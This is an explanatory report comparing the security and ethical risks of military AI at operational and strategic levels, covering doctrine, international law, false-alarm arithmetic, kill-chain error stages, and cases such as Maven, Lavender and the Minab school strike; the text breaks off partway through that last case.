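# Security and Ethical Risks of AI in Defence: Military Operations and Strategic Decisions Compared

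## What do operational and strategic mean in defence, and where is AI used?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and defence ministries use for tasks that once needed human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, predicting when an engine will fail, drafting a briefing or steering a munition. Some of it runs on board drones, and some runs in headquarters and ministries, where it sorts intelligence, proposes plans and answers staff officers' questions. Until recently, diplomats discussed military AI mainly in terms of weapons that choose their own targets. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which covers uses well beyond weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes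 it as the first UN resolution on AI in the military context.

The security risks are that an enemy may deceive a system or steal from it, that the system may fail in combat, and that fast automated reactions may draw states into a larger war than they wanted. The ethical risks are that people who should never have been targets may die, and that nobody may be able to answer for the decision. How serious these risks are depends a good deal on whether the software informs a decision by a gunner, a general or a prime minister. Armed forces have established terms for these different levels of decision, but the terms are confusing.

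### Three levels, one case

Suppose two states are at war over a border province, and a surveillance drone films a covered truck at the edge of a wood. The drone's crew and their commander have a few minutes to decide whether the truck is a missile launcher or a farm vehicle, and whether to fire. This is a tactical decision, made at the level where units are in contact with an adversary.

The sighting also goes up to a joint headquarters, which has several hundred similar sightings. Staff there want to know how the launchers move and what supplies them. Their commander decides which launchers, depots and bridges to strike over the coming week, in what order and with which aircraft, so that the strikes together halt the enemy's offensive. This is the operational level, where commanders combine many tactical actions into a campaign.

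By the end of the week, the strike list is missing a third of the launchers, which are in a neighbouring country that has let the enemy use its territory. Striking them would bring that country into the war, and the campaign commander has no authority to take that step. The defence chief, the minister and the cabinet have to decide, at the strategic level.

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine*, each level has, in theory, its own purpose, time horizon and command structure. At the operational level, the middle one, the commander raises or lowers the intensity of a campaign by changing the number, type, location or limits of its tactical operations. In practice, according to the same document, the levels blur, and political necessity may lead strategic leaders to direct a single tactical act themselves, bypassing the operational level. In the case above, a minister worried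 about the neighbour might watch the drone's video and decide what to do about that one truck.

Soviet theorists developed the idea of a middle level between tactics and strategy in the 1920s and 1930s, and the US Army adopted it in its 1982 field manual. Some officers doubt that dividing war into levels is much use. *Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020) argues that the model did its original job of linking tactics to military strategy but represents the link to national policy badly, because strategy has spread far beyond the military. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Does operational level exist* reports a stronger objection, that operational art is a "myth", and a milder one, that Soviet writers saw it as fluid and did not tie it to a fixed echelon. These criticisms weaken the case for treating a level as a place or a rank. They are less damaging if a level describes what someone is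 deciding and how far the consequences reach.

In military doctrine, "operational" refers to the level between tactical and strategic. In everyday speech, and in much writing about AI, it means the practical running of things, as opposed to "strategic" matters, and so includes the work of both drone crews and headquarters. British doctrine also uses "operational domains" for sea, land, air, space, and cyber and electromagnetic activity, and states that this term is unrelated to the operational level. Below, *operations* means the conduct of missions and campaigns, at both the tactical and operational levels, while *operational level* keeps its doctrinal meaning. *Strategic level* covers decisions by ministers, defence chiefs and governments on war, deterrence, forces, budgets and alliances.

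### Who decides

A drone crew fires under rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may use force, and for many targets it must first ask a higher commander. In Britain, the joint commander is responsible for the operational level and has a task-force commander in the theatre of war. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations (AJP-3)* gives commanders direction for joint operations at this level.

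Very few people decide whether to go to war. In the UK, the prime minister alone has the power to commit forces to armed conflict, in consultation with the Cabinet and with advice from the National Security Council and the Chief of the Defence Staff, according to Full Fact's *Does parliament get a vote on military intervention?*. Parliament's role rests on a convention, which the government accepted in 2011, that the House of Commons should have the chance to debate military action first, except in an emergency. The convention has constrained the government in practice. On 29 August 2013, MPs rejected intervention in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and David Cameron became the first prime minister to lose such a vote since Lord North in 1782, according to the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war*.

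Governments have also acted without a vote. British forces struck Syrian chemical weapons facilities in April 2018 and Houthi forces in Yemen in January 2024 before MPs had voted. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* regards the Houthi strikes as premeditated because the British and US governments had been considering them for days. In 2026 Keir Starmer's government authorised defensive action over Iran before any Commons statement or vote, according to Parliament Matters' *Starmer, Iran, and Parliament's role in war powers*. A private member's bill, the UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* (2026), would make the convention a legal requirement, with exemptions. The check is currently weakest when a government believes it has the least time, which is also when it would most welcome a fast AI assessment.

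In the United States, Congress has the power to declare war and the president commands the armed forces, though presidents have often used force without a declaration.

### What the systems take in and put out

Five kinds of system matter here, and the truck at the edge of the wood could pass through several of them in an hour.

An image classifier assigns a photograph, video frame or radar return a label and a score, for example "launcher, 0.87". The score shows how strongly the input matches one of the categories the developers trained the classifier on. It can be read as an 87 per cent chance that the object is a launcher only if someone has checked such scores against known cases in similar conditions. In 2025 the Indian Army patented a classifier that compares live images or radar signals with a database of stored ones.

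A decision-support system takes in data from many sources, such as the classifier's labels, intercepted communications, satellite images and the positions of friendly aircraft. It gives predictions, options or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. At the joint headquarters, such a system might merge four sightings of the truck into one, rank the launchers by threat and suggest an aircraft for each.

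A large language model (LLM), the basis of chatbots, generates text in response to a written request and any documents the user supplies. An officer might ask one to condense two hundred intelligence reports into a page for the minister, and that page will read smoothly even if it is wrong.

An AI agent is usually an LLM with access to software tools. Given a goal, it chooses a tool, runs it, reads the result and chooses again. Its outputs are actions, such as searching a database, revising a flight plan or sending a message to another headquarters. A mistake in an LLM's text has no effect until somebody reads it, whereas an agent may already have acted on the mistake.

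An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to apply force. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The definition is based on what the weapon does and doesn't specify the technique inside it, so an autonomous weapon need not contain anything like a chatbot. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that circles an area in search of enemy radars, may already qualify. The Congressional Research Service reports that its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous and that some analysts consider it an autonomous weapon. Israel has exported it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

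The Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares briefings for the US Congress, wrote in April that the Defense Department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model (one of the newest general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon system. This does not rule out secret programmes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has acknowledged that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but argues that today's frontier models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous ones.

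### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* includes "fire and forget" weapons in this class because a person chooses the target, even though the missile may steer itself after launch. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon is fully autonomous and nobody intervenes after activating it.

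US policy requires human judgement over the use of force, though readers often take it to require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains this judgement as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force employs the weapon. A commander exercises that judgement by assessing where the weapon will operate and deciding that it suits the area and that the law allows its use, even if the weapon then finds its own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The military case for them is strongest where jamming has cut the radio link, since a weapon that needs an operator's permission to attack is useless without that link.

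Officials and companies also use "human in the loop" to describe software that never fires anything. Decision-support systems and models that draft advice for a cabinet have a human in the loop by definition, because they only recommend. The phrase is therefore fairly useful for distinguishing one weapon from another, but it indicates very little about how much a person contributes when approving a recommended list.

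### Two bodies of law

International law treats the strike on the truck and the widening of the war under separate rules. International humanitarian law, also called *jus in bello*, governs how war is fought. It binds every side equally, regardless of the reasons for the war or the justice of their cause, according to *Jus ad bellum jus in bello* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An invading soldier therefore owes the farmer in the truck the same duties as a soldier defending the country.

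Three of those duties bear on targeting. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military objectives. *Understanding international humanitarian law*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, lists it first among the principles. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions* require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The crew must therefore ask what the truck is, who is near it, and whether another pass of the drone would settle the doubt.

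The rules on when a state may use force at all, *jus ad bellum*, apply to governments. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids a state to threaten or use force against another's territory or political independence. The two settled exceptions are self-defence and action that the Security Council has authorised under Chapter VII. Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and lawyers still dispute whether it covers pre-emptive strikes or responses to attacks by non-state groups, as RULAC's *Use of force*, part of a database on armed conflicts, notes. The cabinet in the example has to ask whether the neighbour's conduct gives it a right of self-defence against that country, and the drone's video provides almost no evidence on that question.

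"Proportionate" means different things at the operational and strategic levels. A crew weighs civilian harm against military advantage in one attack, while a cabinet weighs the whole use of force against the armed attack that provoked it. A campaign can pass one test and fail the other. Software that estimates civilian casualties from a given bomb helps only with the crew's judgement.

### Where AI is in use

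Public debate has concentrated on the last seconds before a weapon fires. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), another UNIDIR study, draws on a literature review, interviews and an expert workshop to identify 18 "upstream" tasks that precede the selection and engagement of a target. These tasks fall within command and control, information management, logistics and training. The study covers what is technically feasible up to about 2035, not what armed forces have adopted. Grand-Clément also suggests that upstream uses may spread more easily because they are less visible and so less controversial, although their results still inform strikes.

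The benefits that Persi Paoli and colleagues expect are largely in this upstream work. They include faster analysis of large volumes of data, better-maintained equipment, more realistic training, and possibly closer adherence to humanitarian law if planning tools include detailed proportionality assessments. The researchers say these benefits depend on states developing and using the systems responsibly.

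| Level | What the AI does | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Keeps an attack drone effective under jamming | Ukrainian autonomous drones, built to withstand Russian interference in flight | 2024 |
| Tactical | Forecasts wind and weather for long-range artillery | India's Project Anumaan, in the conflict with Pakistan | 2025 |
| Tactical | Identifies targets for air strikes | US operations in Iraq and Syria | 2024 |
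| Operational | Compiles lists of targets | Israel's Habsora (buildings) and Lavender (people), in Gaza | 2023–24 |
| Operational | Merges sensor feeds into one picture for commanders | Indian Army, in the conflict with Pakistan | 2025 |
| Operational | Supports a large strike campaign | The US Maven Smart System, with a version of the chatbot Grok, against Iran | 2026 |
| Strategic | Integrates data across a whole defence department | US Defense Department trials of LLMs | 2023 |
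| Strategic | Plays the supreme commander in war simulations | A laboratory at China's National Defense University | 2024 |
| Strategic | Helps staff with research and documents | GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's AI platform | December 2025 |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. The US government disclosed the use of Grok in court filings in June 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil. Lavender is known mainly from journalists' investigations. The Chinese AI commander is a laboratory system that runs only in simulation. Some placements are also rough. For example, a force planner and a payroll clerk can both use GenAI.mil, but only the planner's work is strategic. The strategic rows cover staff work and war-gaming, and none involves a cabinet asking a model whether to go to war.

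## Why does the same technology carry different risks at the two levels?

A classifier that picks missile launchers out of drone video and a system that warns of an invasion may use the same technique, and both are sometimes wrong. The risk depends largely on the decision that follows. Armed forces make some decisions thousands of times in a campaign, so they can find out how often their software is wrong and adjust it. A government may face the decision to go to war only a few times in a generation, so it has far fewer cases to learn from.

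### Six features of a decision

| Feature | Operations | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|
| How often the decision recurs | Often: thousands of strikes in one campaign | Rarely: a few decisions on war in a decade |
| How much relevant data exists | Many images, tracks and supply records, though units often keep them in separate files | Few past cases, and adversaries hide or falsify the evidence |
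| How soon an error shows | Within minutes or weeks, if somebody checks | After years, or never |
| How precisely people can state the goal | Fairly precisely: find launchers, within the rules of engagement | Loosely: aims conflict, and they change |
| How much time there is | Seconds to days | Minutes for a missile warning, years for a force plan |
| Whether anyone can undo the harm | Deaths are final, but a commander can stop the next mistaken strike | Deaths are final, and stopping a war usually takes the enemy's agreement |

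Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, and that AI tools helped staff to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. At that scale, a fault that spoiled one strike in a hundred would do damage about 130 times, but it would also occur often enough for an investigator to find the pattern. Britain's decisions on Syria, Yemen and Iran between 2013 and 2026 came years apart, under four prime ministers, so nobody could estimate an error rate from them.

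Strategic errors are also hard to recognise. If an artillery battery runs out of shells two days early, its staff know that the supply forecast was wrong. But if a warning model predicts an invasion, the government mobilises, and no invasion comes, the model may have been wrong or the mobilisation may have deterred the enemy. Officials could still disagree decades later, and the developers would not know whether to correct the model.

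Time is the factor that least clearly separates military operations from strategic decisions. The US process for planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but a head of government warned of a missile attack may have only minutes to respond.

### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) uses the economics of technology to examine what happens to soldiers and commanders when machines take over part of a decision. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, so it covers recognising a truck in a photograph as well as forecasting where the truck will be tomorrow. Judgement means deciding what each outcome is worth, for instance how much danger to a farmer is acceptable for a chance to destroy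 a launcher.

Machine learning has made prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement needed to make predictions useful. Businesses often have both, but an army at war may lack them. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect that armed forces which rely more on AI will depend more on their people.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) sorts military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the goal is clear. Machines have the advantage in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, while people have it in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgements are difficult. Intelligence and planning offer plenty of data but require hard judgements, so people need machines and must spend a lot of effort guiding and auditing them. The essay labels the last combination, a clear goal with poor data,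 an automation risk. The machine has exact instructions but inaccurate information about its surroundings, and may fire on civilians or friendly troops.

An enemy who learns what the software predicts well will try to change the problem so that it predicts less well. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the method to differ at each level. Against a unit, the enemy may poison the data its systems learn from. Against a government, the better target is the cohesion of its armed forces, alliances or society, because its capacity for judgement comes from that cohesion.

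This argument draws on economics and military history, and its predictions about organisations remain largely untested. It also predates the spread of chatbots through defence ministries, and chatbots make the line between prediction and judgement harder to draw. An LLM predicts text, but if a planner asks one whether to strike launchers in a neighbouring country, that text may be a recommendation that depends on how military gain is weighed against allied anger, and no official has chosen that weighting.

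### CSET's questions for commanders

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), turns similar concerns into a framework for officers. It tells commanders to ask whether a decision-support system has a clear scope, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well its users understand its output. The paper was written for the operational level, but many of its examples help to explain why the strategic level is harder.

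Software tends to fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Models that predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. People also change their habits in war, and an enemy has a reason to do so deliberately.

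Some predictions are also much safer to rely on than others. Weather forecasters have long records, dense networks of instruments and a good grasp of the physics, yet they can predict the weather reliably only about a week ahead. People who forecast human decisions have no comparable laws to work from and can't observe opinions directly. Probasco and colleagues would therefore scrutinise a system that forecasts what people will do more closely than one that calculates where a ballistic missile will land. More data would not remove all the uncertainty, just as someone who has seen a fair coin tossed many times knows that heads comes up half the time but still can't predict the next toss.

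Governments have little data on the events they most want to predict, because those events are rare. Analysts can collect huge quantities of social media posts, but the uprisings the posts might predict number in the hundreds at most. Probasco and colleagues report that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models except those based on physics, though staffs still find unvalidated ones useful for organising a decision and challenging assumptions. Probasco and colleagues consider traditional intelligence analysis more valuable where cases are scarce, because an analyst can use knowledge of the particular country and its leaders.

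Users may be prone to automation bias, and LLMs can invent plausible reasons for their recommendations, which can make people more willing to accept bad advice. Headquarters may add to the problem by cutting staff or demanding faster decisions because the software seems easy to use.

Probasco and colleagues also warn against moving a tool from one level to another. An LLM that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be safe because the officer can spot an omission or an invented detail. A senior commander reading the same summary may lack the background to do so. Conversely, a model built for long-term investment decisions may rest on assumptions that make it useless to a commander with an hour to act.

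The proposed remedies are for commanders to set conditions for each use, train and examine operators, recertify units regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and record incidents. Most of these measures rely on repetition. An operator can qualify on a targeting system by working through hundreds of known cases, but a prime minister doesn't have hundreds of wars to practise on. War games are a substitute only to the extent that their designers understand the enemy.

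### How often is an alarm right?

An example with invented numbers and two standard measures shows how much rarity matters. *Sensitivity* is the share of real targets that a system flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless objects that it does not flag.

Suppose a headquarters uses an AI system to screen 10,000 objects, of which 500 (5 per cent) are military. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the system flags 450 of these and misses 50. With a specificity of 95 per cent, it also wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 civilian objects. Only 450 of its 925 alarms, or about 49 per cent, are correct. An officer who knew only the specificity might well expect a much higher figure.

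*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) includes early warning of preparations for war among the uses of AI that officials and companies have proposed. Suppose a government uses such a system over ten years, or 3,650 days, and one attack occurs in that time. The system has a 99 per cent chance of detecting the attack and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on each quiet day. Over 3,649 quiet days it would raise about 36 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are right is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 36.49), or 2.6 per cent. This system has a higher detection rate and a lower false-alarm rate than the screening system, but its alarms are far less likely to be right because attacks are so rare.

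The headquarters can measure and improve the share of its alarms that are right, which is now 49 per cent. By checking 400 randomly chosen alarms, analysts can estimate the true figure to within about five percentage points. If engineers then raise specificity to 99 per cent without losing sensitivity, false alarms fall from 475 to 95, and 83 per cent of alarms are right. Staff could instead require confirmation from a second sensor. If it has the same error rates as the original system and makes its mistakes independently, about 94 per cent of confirmed alarms are right, but another 45 targets are missed. Staff can check both false alarms and misses against actual cases, although this takes effort and the misses are harder to count, since the original system's 50 missed targets are among the 9,075 objects it did not flag.

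Officials can count the warning system's false alarms and try to reduce them, but real attacks are too rare for them to check its claimed sensitivity of 99 per cent. If the system detects the only attack in a decade, that result is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 3 to 100 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that sensitivity is at least 99 per cent, the system would have to detect about 300 attacks in a row, which would take about 3,000 years at one attack a decade. Engineers who adjust the system to give fewer false alarms might also make it miss a real attack, and they couldn't find this out beforehand.

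The rate of one attack in ten years is a guess. If the true rate were one in a century, only about 0.3 per cent of alarms would be right. During a crisis, officials might put the daily chance of attack at one in 50, and the same alarm would then be right about two times in three. How seriously to take the alarm therefore depends on a political estimate that the system does not supply. Even an alarm that is right 2.6 per cent of the time helps by narrowing 3,650 days to about 37 that deserve a closer look, but it is far too weak to justify a counterattack.

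### Do machines suit tactics and humans strategy?

The common rule of thumb that armed forces should leave tactics to machines and strategy to people is right about the decision to go to war, where data are scarce and judgement is hard. It is less reliable elsewhere, although these figures seem to support it.

Logistics and administration, the tasks that Goldfarb and Lindsay consider best suited to automation, exist at every level. Their example of an automation risk, the targeting error, is tactical. They also cite General Charles Krulak's "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose conduct in a politically complicated place can have strategic consequences. Such a soldier needs more political judgement than the rule allows for. Calculating where a ballistic missile will land, by contrast, is part of strategic warning, and a computer does it far better than a person.

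The best-known gain comes from the operational level. In 2022, 20 members of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. This compares only staff numbers, so it doesn't show whether the 20 made fewer mistakes. Sensors and networks had also improved since 2003, which may explain part of the reduction. Still, even a much smaller reduction would matter to a force short of trained staff.

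Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think planners could achieve similar savings in resupplying artillery and in the 72-hour air planning cycle, with people still making the decisions. The software they propose does not yet exist. The main obstacle they found was access to data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. Operations may therefore lack usable data even when plenty exists.

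*Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal, takes the more radical view that people will have to give up operations altogether. It predicts that, in conflicts beyond 2030, AI will entirely control at least the most decisive early engagements, and that any force with humans in or on the loop will lose. The prediction depends on developers first achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Speed is a serious argument for this view, but software has the least experience of an enemy in the opening engagements of a war, so automation may be least reliable when speed matters most.

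Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, suggest a better approach than sorting by level. They developed a framework for judging whether a given AI system suits a given problem in US Air Force command. Within the same headquarters, software might safely plan fuel deliveries for a strike but be a poor guide to how the enemy's government will respond to it.

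### What research has neglected

In March 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissioned a short scoping study from RAND Europe. In that study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) observed that much existing research dealt with the tactical level or with non-military topics such as AI safety, and neglected how military uses of AI create risks and opportunities at the strategic level.

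RAND's main concerns include AI that gives non-state groups new means of attack, changes in the balance between offence and defence, effects on escalation and nuclear deterrence, and the possible arrival of AGI. They also include the erosion of international institutions and the use and export of AI for repression. Black and colleagues considered deep uncertainty one of their most important findings, and offered their priorities as a first attempt for others to revise as evidence improved. That is reasonable for a scoping study, which maps a subject without measuring how likely each danger is.

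Later work has filled some of the gap. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) analyses what will make states militarily competitive, including regulation and access to talent, data and computing power, and discusses the dangers of a race for AGI. However, he says research still usually focuses on tactical applications, autonomous weapons and targeting.

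Most of RAND's list concerns how AI affects relations between states. Less of it covers what happens inside a ministry when officials use AI to prepare a decision. CSET's research on senior decision-makers is also at an early stage, and its researchers Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco left uses by higher headquarters to a later paper.

### Up to ministers or down to units?

AI could affect who makes decisions as well as how good they are. If software gives a distant headquarters a clear view of the battlefield, senior people may be tempted to direct every unit themselves. The alternative is *mission command*, in which senior commanders set the objective and local commanders choose how to achieve it.

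The economic account allows AI either to centralise decisions or to leave more of them to junior personnel. Where leaders can specify in advance what to do in each situation, one decision at the top can govern thousands of machines, which favours centralisation. Where situations vary too much for that, somebody has to interpret each prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient. They think war is usually more like diabetes, and so expect junior personnel to exercise more judgement. Their reasoning works well when the judgement depends on local detail, but if a strike might bring a neighbouring country into the war, the judgement belongs to ministers.

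Armed forces had reasons to delegate before the current wave of AI. Kikuchi's *Mission Command in Networked Forces* recounts that the US Navy and Air Force formally adopted mission command after critics accused both of centralising too much. One reason was the expectation that China or Russia would attack US command networks in a war. A unit that can't act without headquarters is helpless once the link fails. Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes a US Army general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". It also reports that experts advise using AI to support local initiative.

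*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, comes to a similar conclusion. It compares centralised with decentralised command as one of four contests that AI might alter, and recommends that US forces look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mission command, along with large numbers of weapons, deception and resilience to cyberattack. The reason, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, is that command is limited more by information than by brainpower. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI makes both more capable without removing that difference. The argument is persuasive where the enemy is jamming communications or using decoys, but weaker where a force can send everything it sees back to headquarters. RAND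 calls its assessment preliminary.

A smaller staff isn't evidence of delegation, because a small staff with good software can control more units as easily as it can let them decide for themselves. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much since Napoleon* (2025) reports that a team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects AI agents to take over routine staff work and reverse the growth of headquarters. A related analysis in The Republic of Agora (2025) reports that smaller staffs consistently produced more viable options than larger traditional ones, and did so faster. It also warns that decentralised agents can pull a force in different directions unless they share a command logic.

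A country's political system may affect these risks more than the software does. Some Chinese military researchers favour mission command to cope with the demands of future war, but Beijing prefers central political control of the armed forces, according to RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (2026). Two countries could buy similar systems, and one could use them to delegate authority while the other used them to centralise it.

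This evidence is mostly about commanders and their staffs rather than ministers. British doctrine already accepts that political leaders may sometimes direct a single tactical act, and better software would make that easier. To tell whether software has made such direction more common, researchers would need to compare the rank of the person who approved each kind of strike before and after a force adopted it, using records that only governments could provide.

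## What can go wrong when AI helps to choose targets?

The "kill chain" is the military term for the steps that lead from raw intelligence to an attack. In the United States, it has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who develop targets and match weapons to them), lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). AI can help at almost every stage, and each stage has a typical error.

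### From collection to assessment

Suppose the joint headquarters in the border war has a building on its list, which its records describe as a workshop for missile launchers.

*Collection* brings together satellite images, intercepted calls, drone video and older records. The typical error is stale data. A workshop in the records may have closed years ago, and software that reads the old record will repeat the error unless newer data contradict it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the main US database of military targets, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

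*Detection* means finding objects of interest in all this material, and it goes wrong when the system misclassifies an object. A classifier might label a delivery lorry outside the building as a launcher because shadows make its load look like a tube. Military Times reported that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission that small changes in input can substantially change such systems' output. People also misidentify targets, as they did before a US drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

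*Nomination* puts a building or a person forward as a target. Images can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so a system that nominates people has to use a proxy, such as whom they phone, how often they change handsets or where they spend the night. A paramedic or a fighter's cousin may fit the same pattern. Training data can make this worse. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reviewed Israel's 2021 war in Gaza and found that one Israeli system had data on targets but none on rejected candidates, because analysts had discarded that intelligence. A model trained on such data has few examples of harmless buildings to learn from.

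*Legal and collateral-damage review* comes next. Lawyers ask whether the building is a military objective, and planners estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. The planners may miscount, since an estimate based on mobile phones would miss small children, and one based on last week's video would miss a family who moved in yesterday. Earlier mistakes can also distort the review. If the record says "workshop", planners may take the people going in and out for military technicians and see a crowded building as a more valuable target.

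At *approval*, a commander accepts or rejects the target, often with little time to examine it. Commanders typically err by treating the earlier checks as independent when they aren't. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 80 per cent of bad targets. If they work from separate evidence, 4 per cent get past both. If they both read the same faulty record, as many as 20 per cent may get through, and a third reviewer using that record would add nothing.

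During the *strike*, the situation at the target may change after it was last observed. A cruise missile can take more than an hour to reach a distant target, and a school day could begin in that time.

*Assessment* is meant to establish what the strike did. Analysts usually work from images, and a collapsed building looks much the same whoever was inside. Without follow-up on the ground, a mistaken strike may stay in the records as a success. Developers who later train software on those records would be teaching it to repeat the mistake.

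### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone video with machine learning. Its Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, now merges over 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, and staff use it for everything from targeting to directing forces. Planners can assemble a strike in a single program by clicking, dragging and dropping, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The system runs on Gotham, a Palantir platform that police forces and private companies also use, and incorporates some output from LLMs such as Anthropic's Claude.

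Maven comes between incoming intelligence and later review. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran and helped to choose the weapons to attack them. It therefore affects which targets lawyers and commanders see, and in what order, even though they still make the decisions.

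In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and check how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in a Pentagon inquiry. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners had chosen many of those targets before the war began, so the strike rate does not measure how quickly they made decisions. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

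These figures establish that Maven is fast and widespread. They contain no information about how often its targets are correct.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system, or Habsora in Hebrew, searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that resemble known enemy sites, and recommends them to an analyst. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) until 2023, said that human analysts had produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the war of May 2021 the targeting division that used the Gospel produced 100 a day, and that Israel attacked half of them. The Gospel accounted for only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war. By mid-December 2023 the IDF said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in the new war in Gaza. NPR, the US broadcaster, could not determine how many of them had come from the Gospel.

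In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony, which they shared with the Guardian, from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that lists suspected militants. The officers said Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The IDF approved it for sweeping use after checking a sample of the list and finding 90 per cent of the sample accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Others described a second program, "Where's Daddy?", that tracked suspected militants until they went home. Two said the air force usually attacked low-ranking men with unguided bombs, which could destroy the whole house.

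If the 90 per cent accuracy rate held across the full list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on it. Nobody outside the IDF knows how many of those men it attacked. The 90 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers accepted as proof of membership, and it applies only to the cut-off score in use at the time. An officer who lowers the cut-off to get more targets adds men about whom the evidence is weaker. Even if every name were correct, a bomb that killed a fighter at home might also kill his family.

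The IDF rejected much of this account. It said that some of the claims were baseless and that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF and the officers agree that software compiled the information and that people made the decisions, but they disagree about how much checking those people did. The IDF has not published the records that would settle the disagreement.

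### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound.

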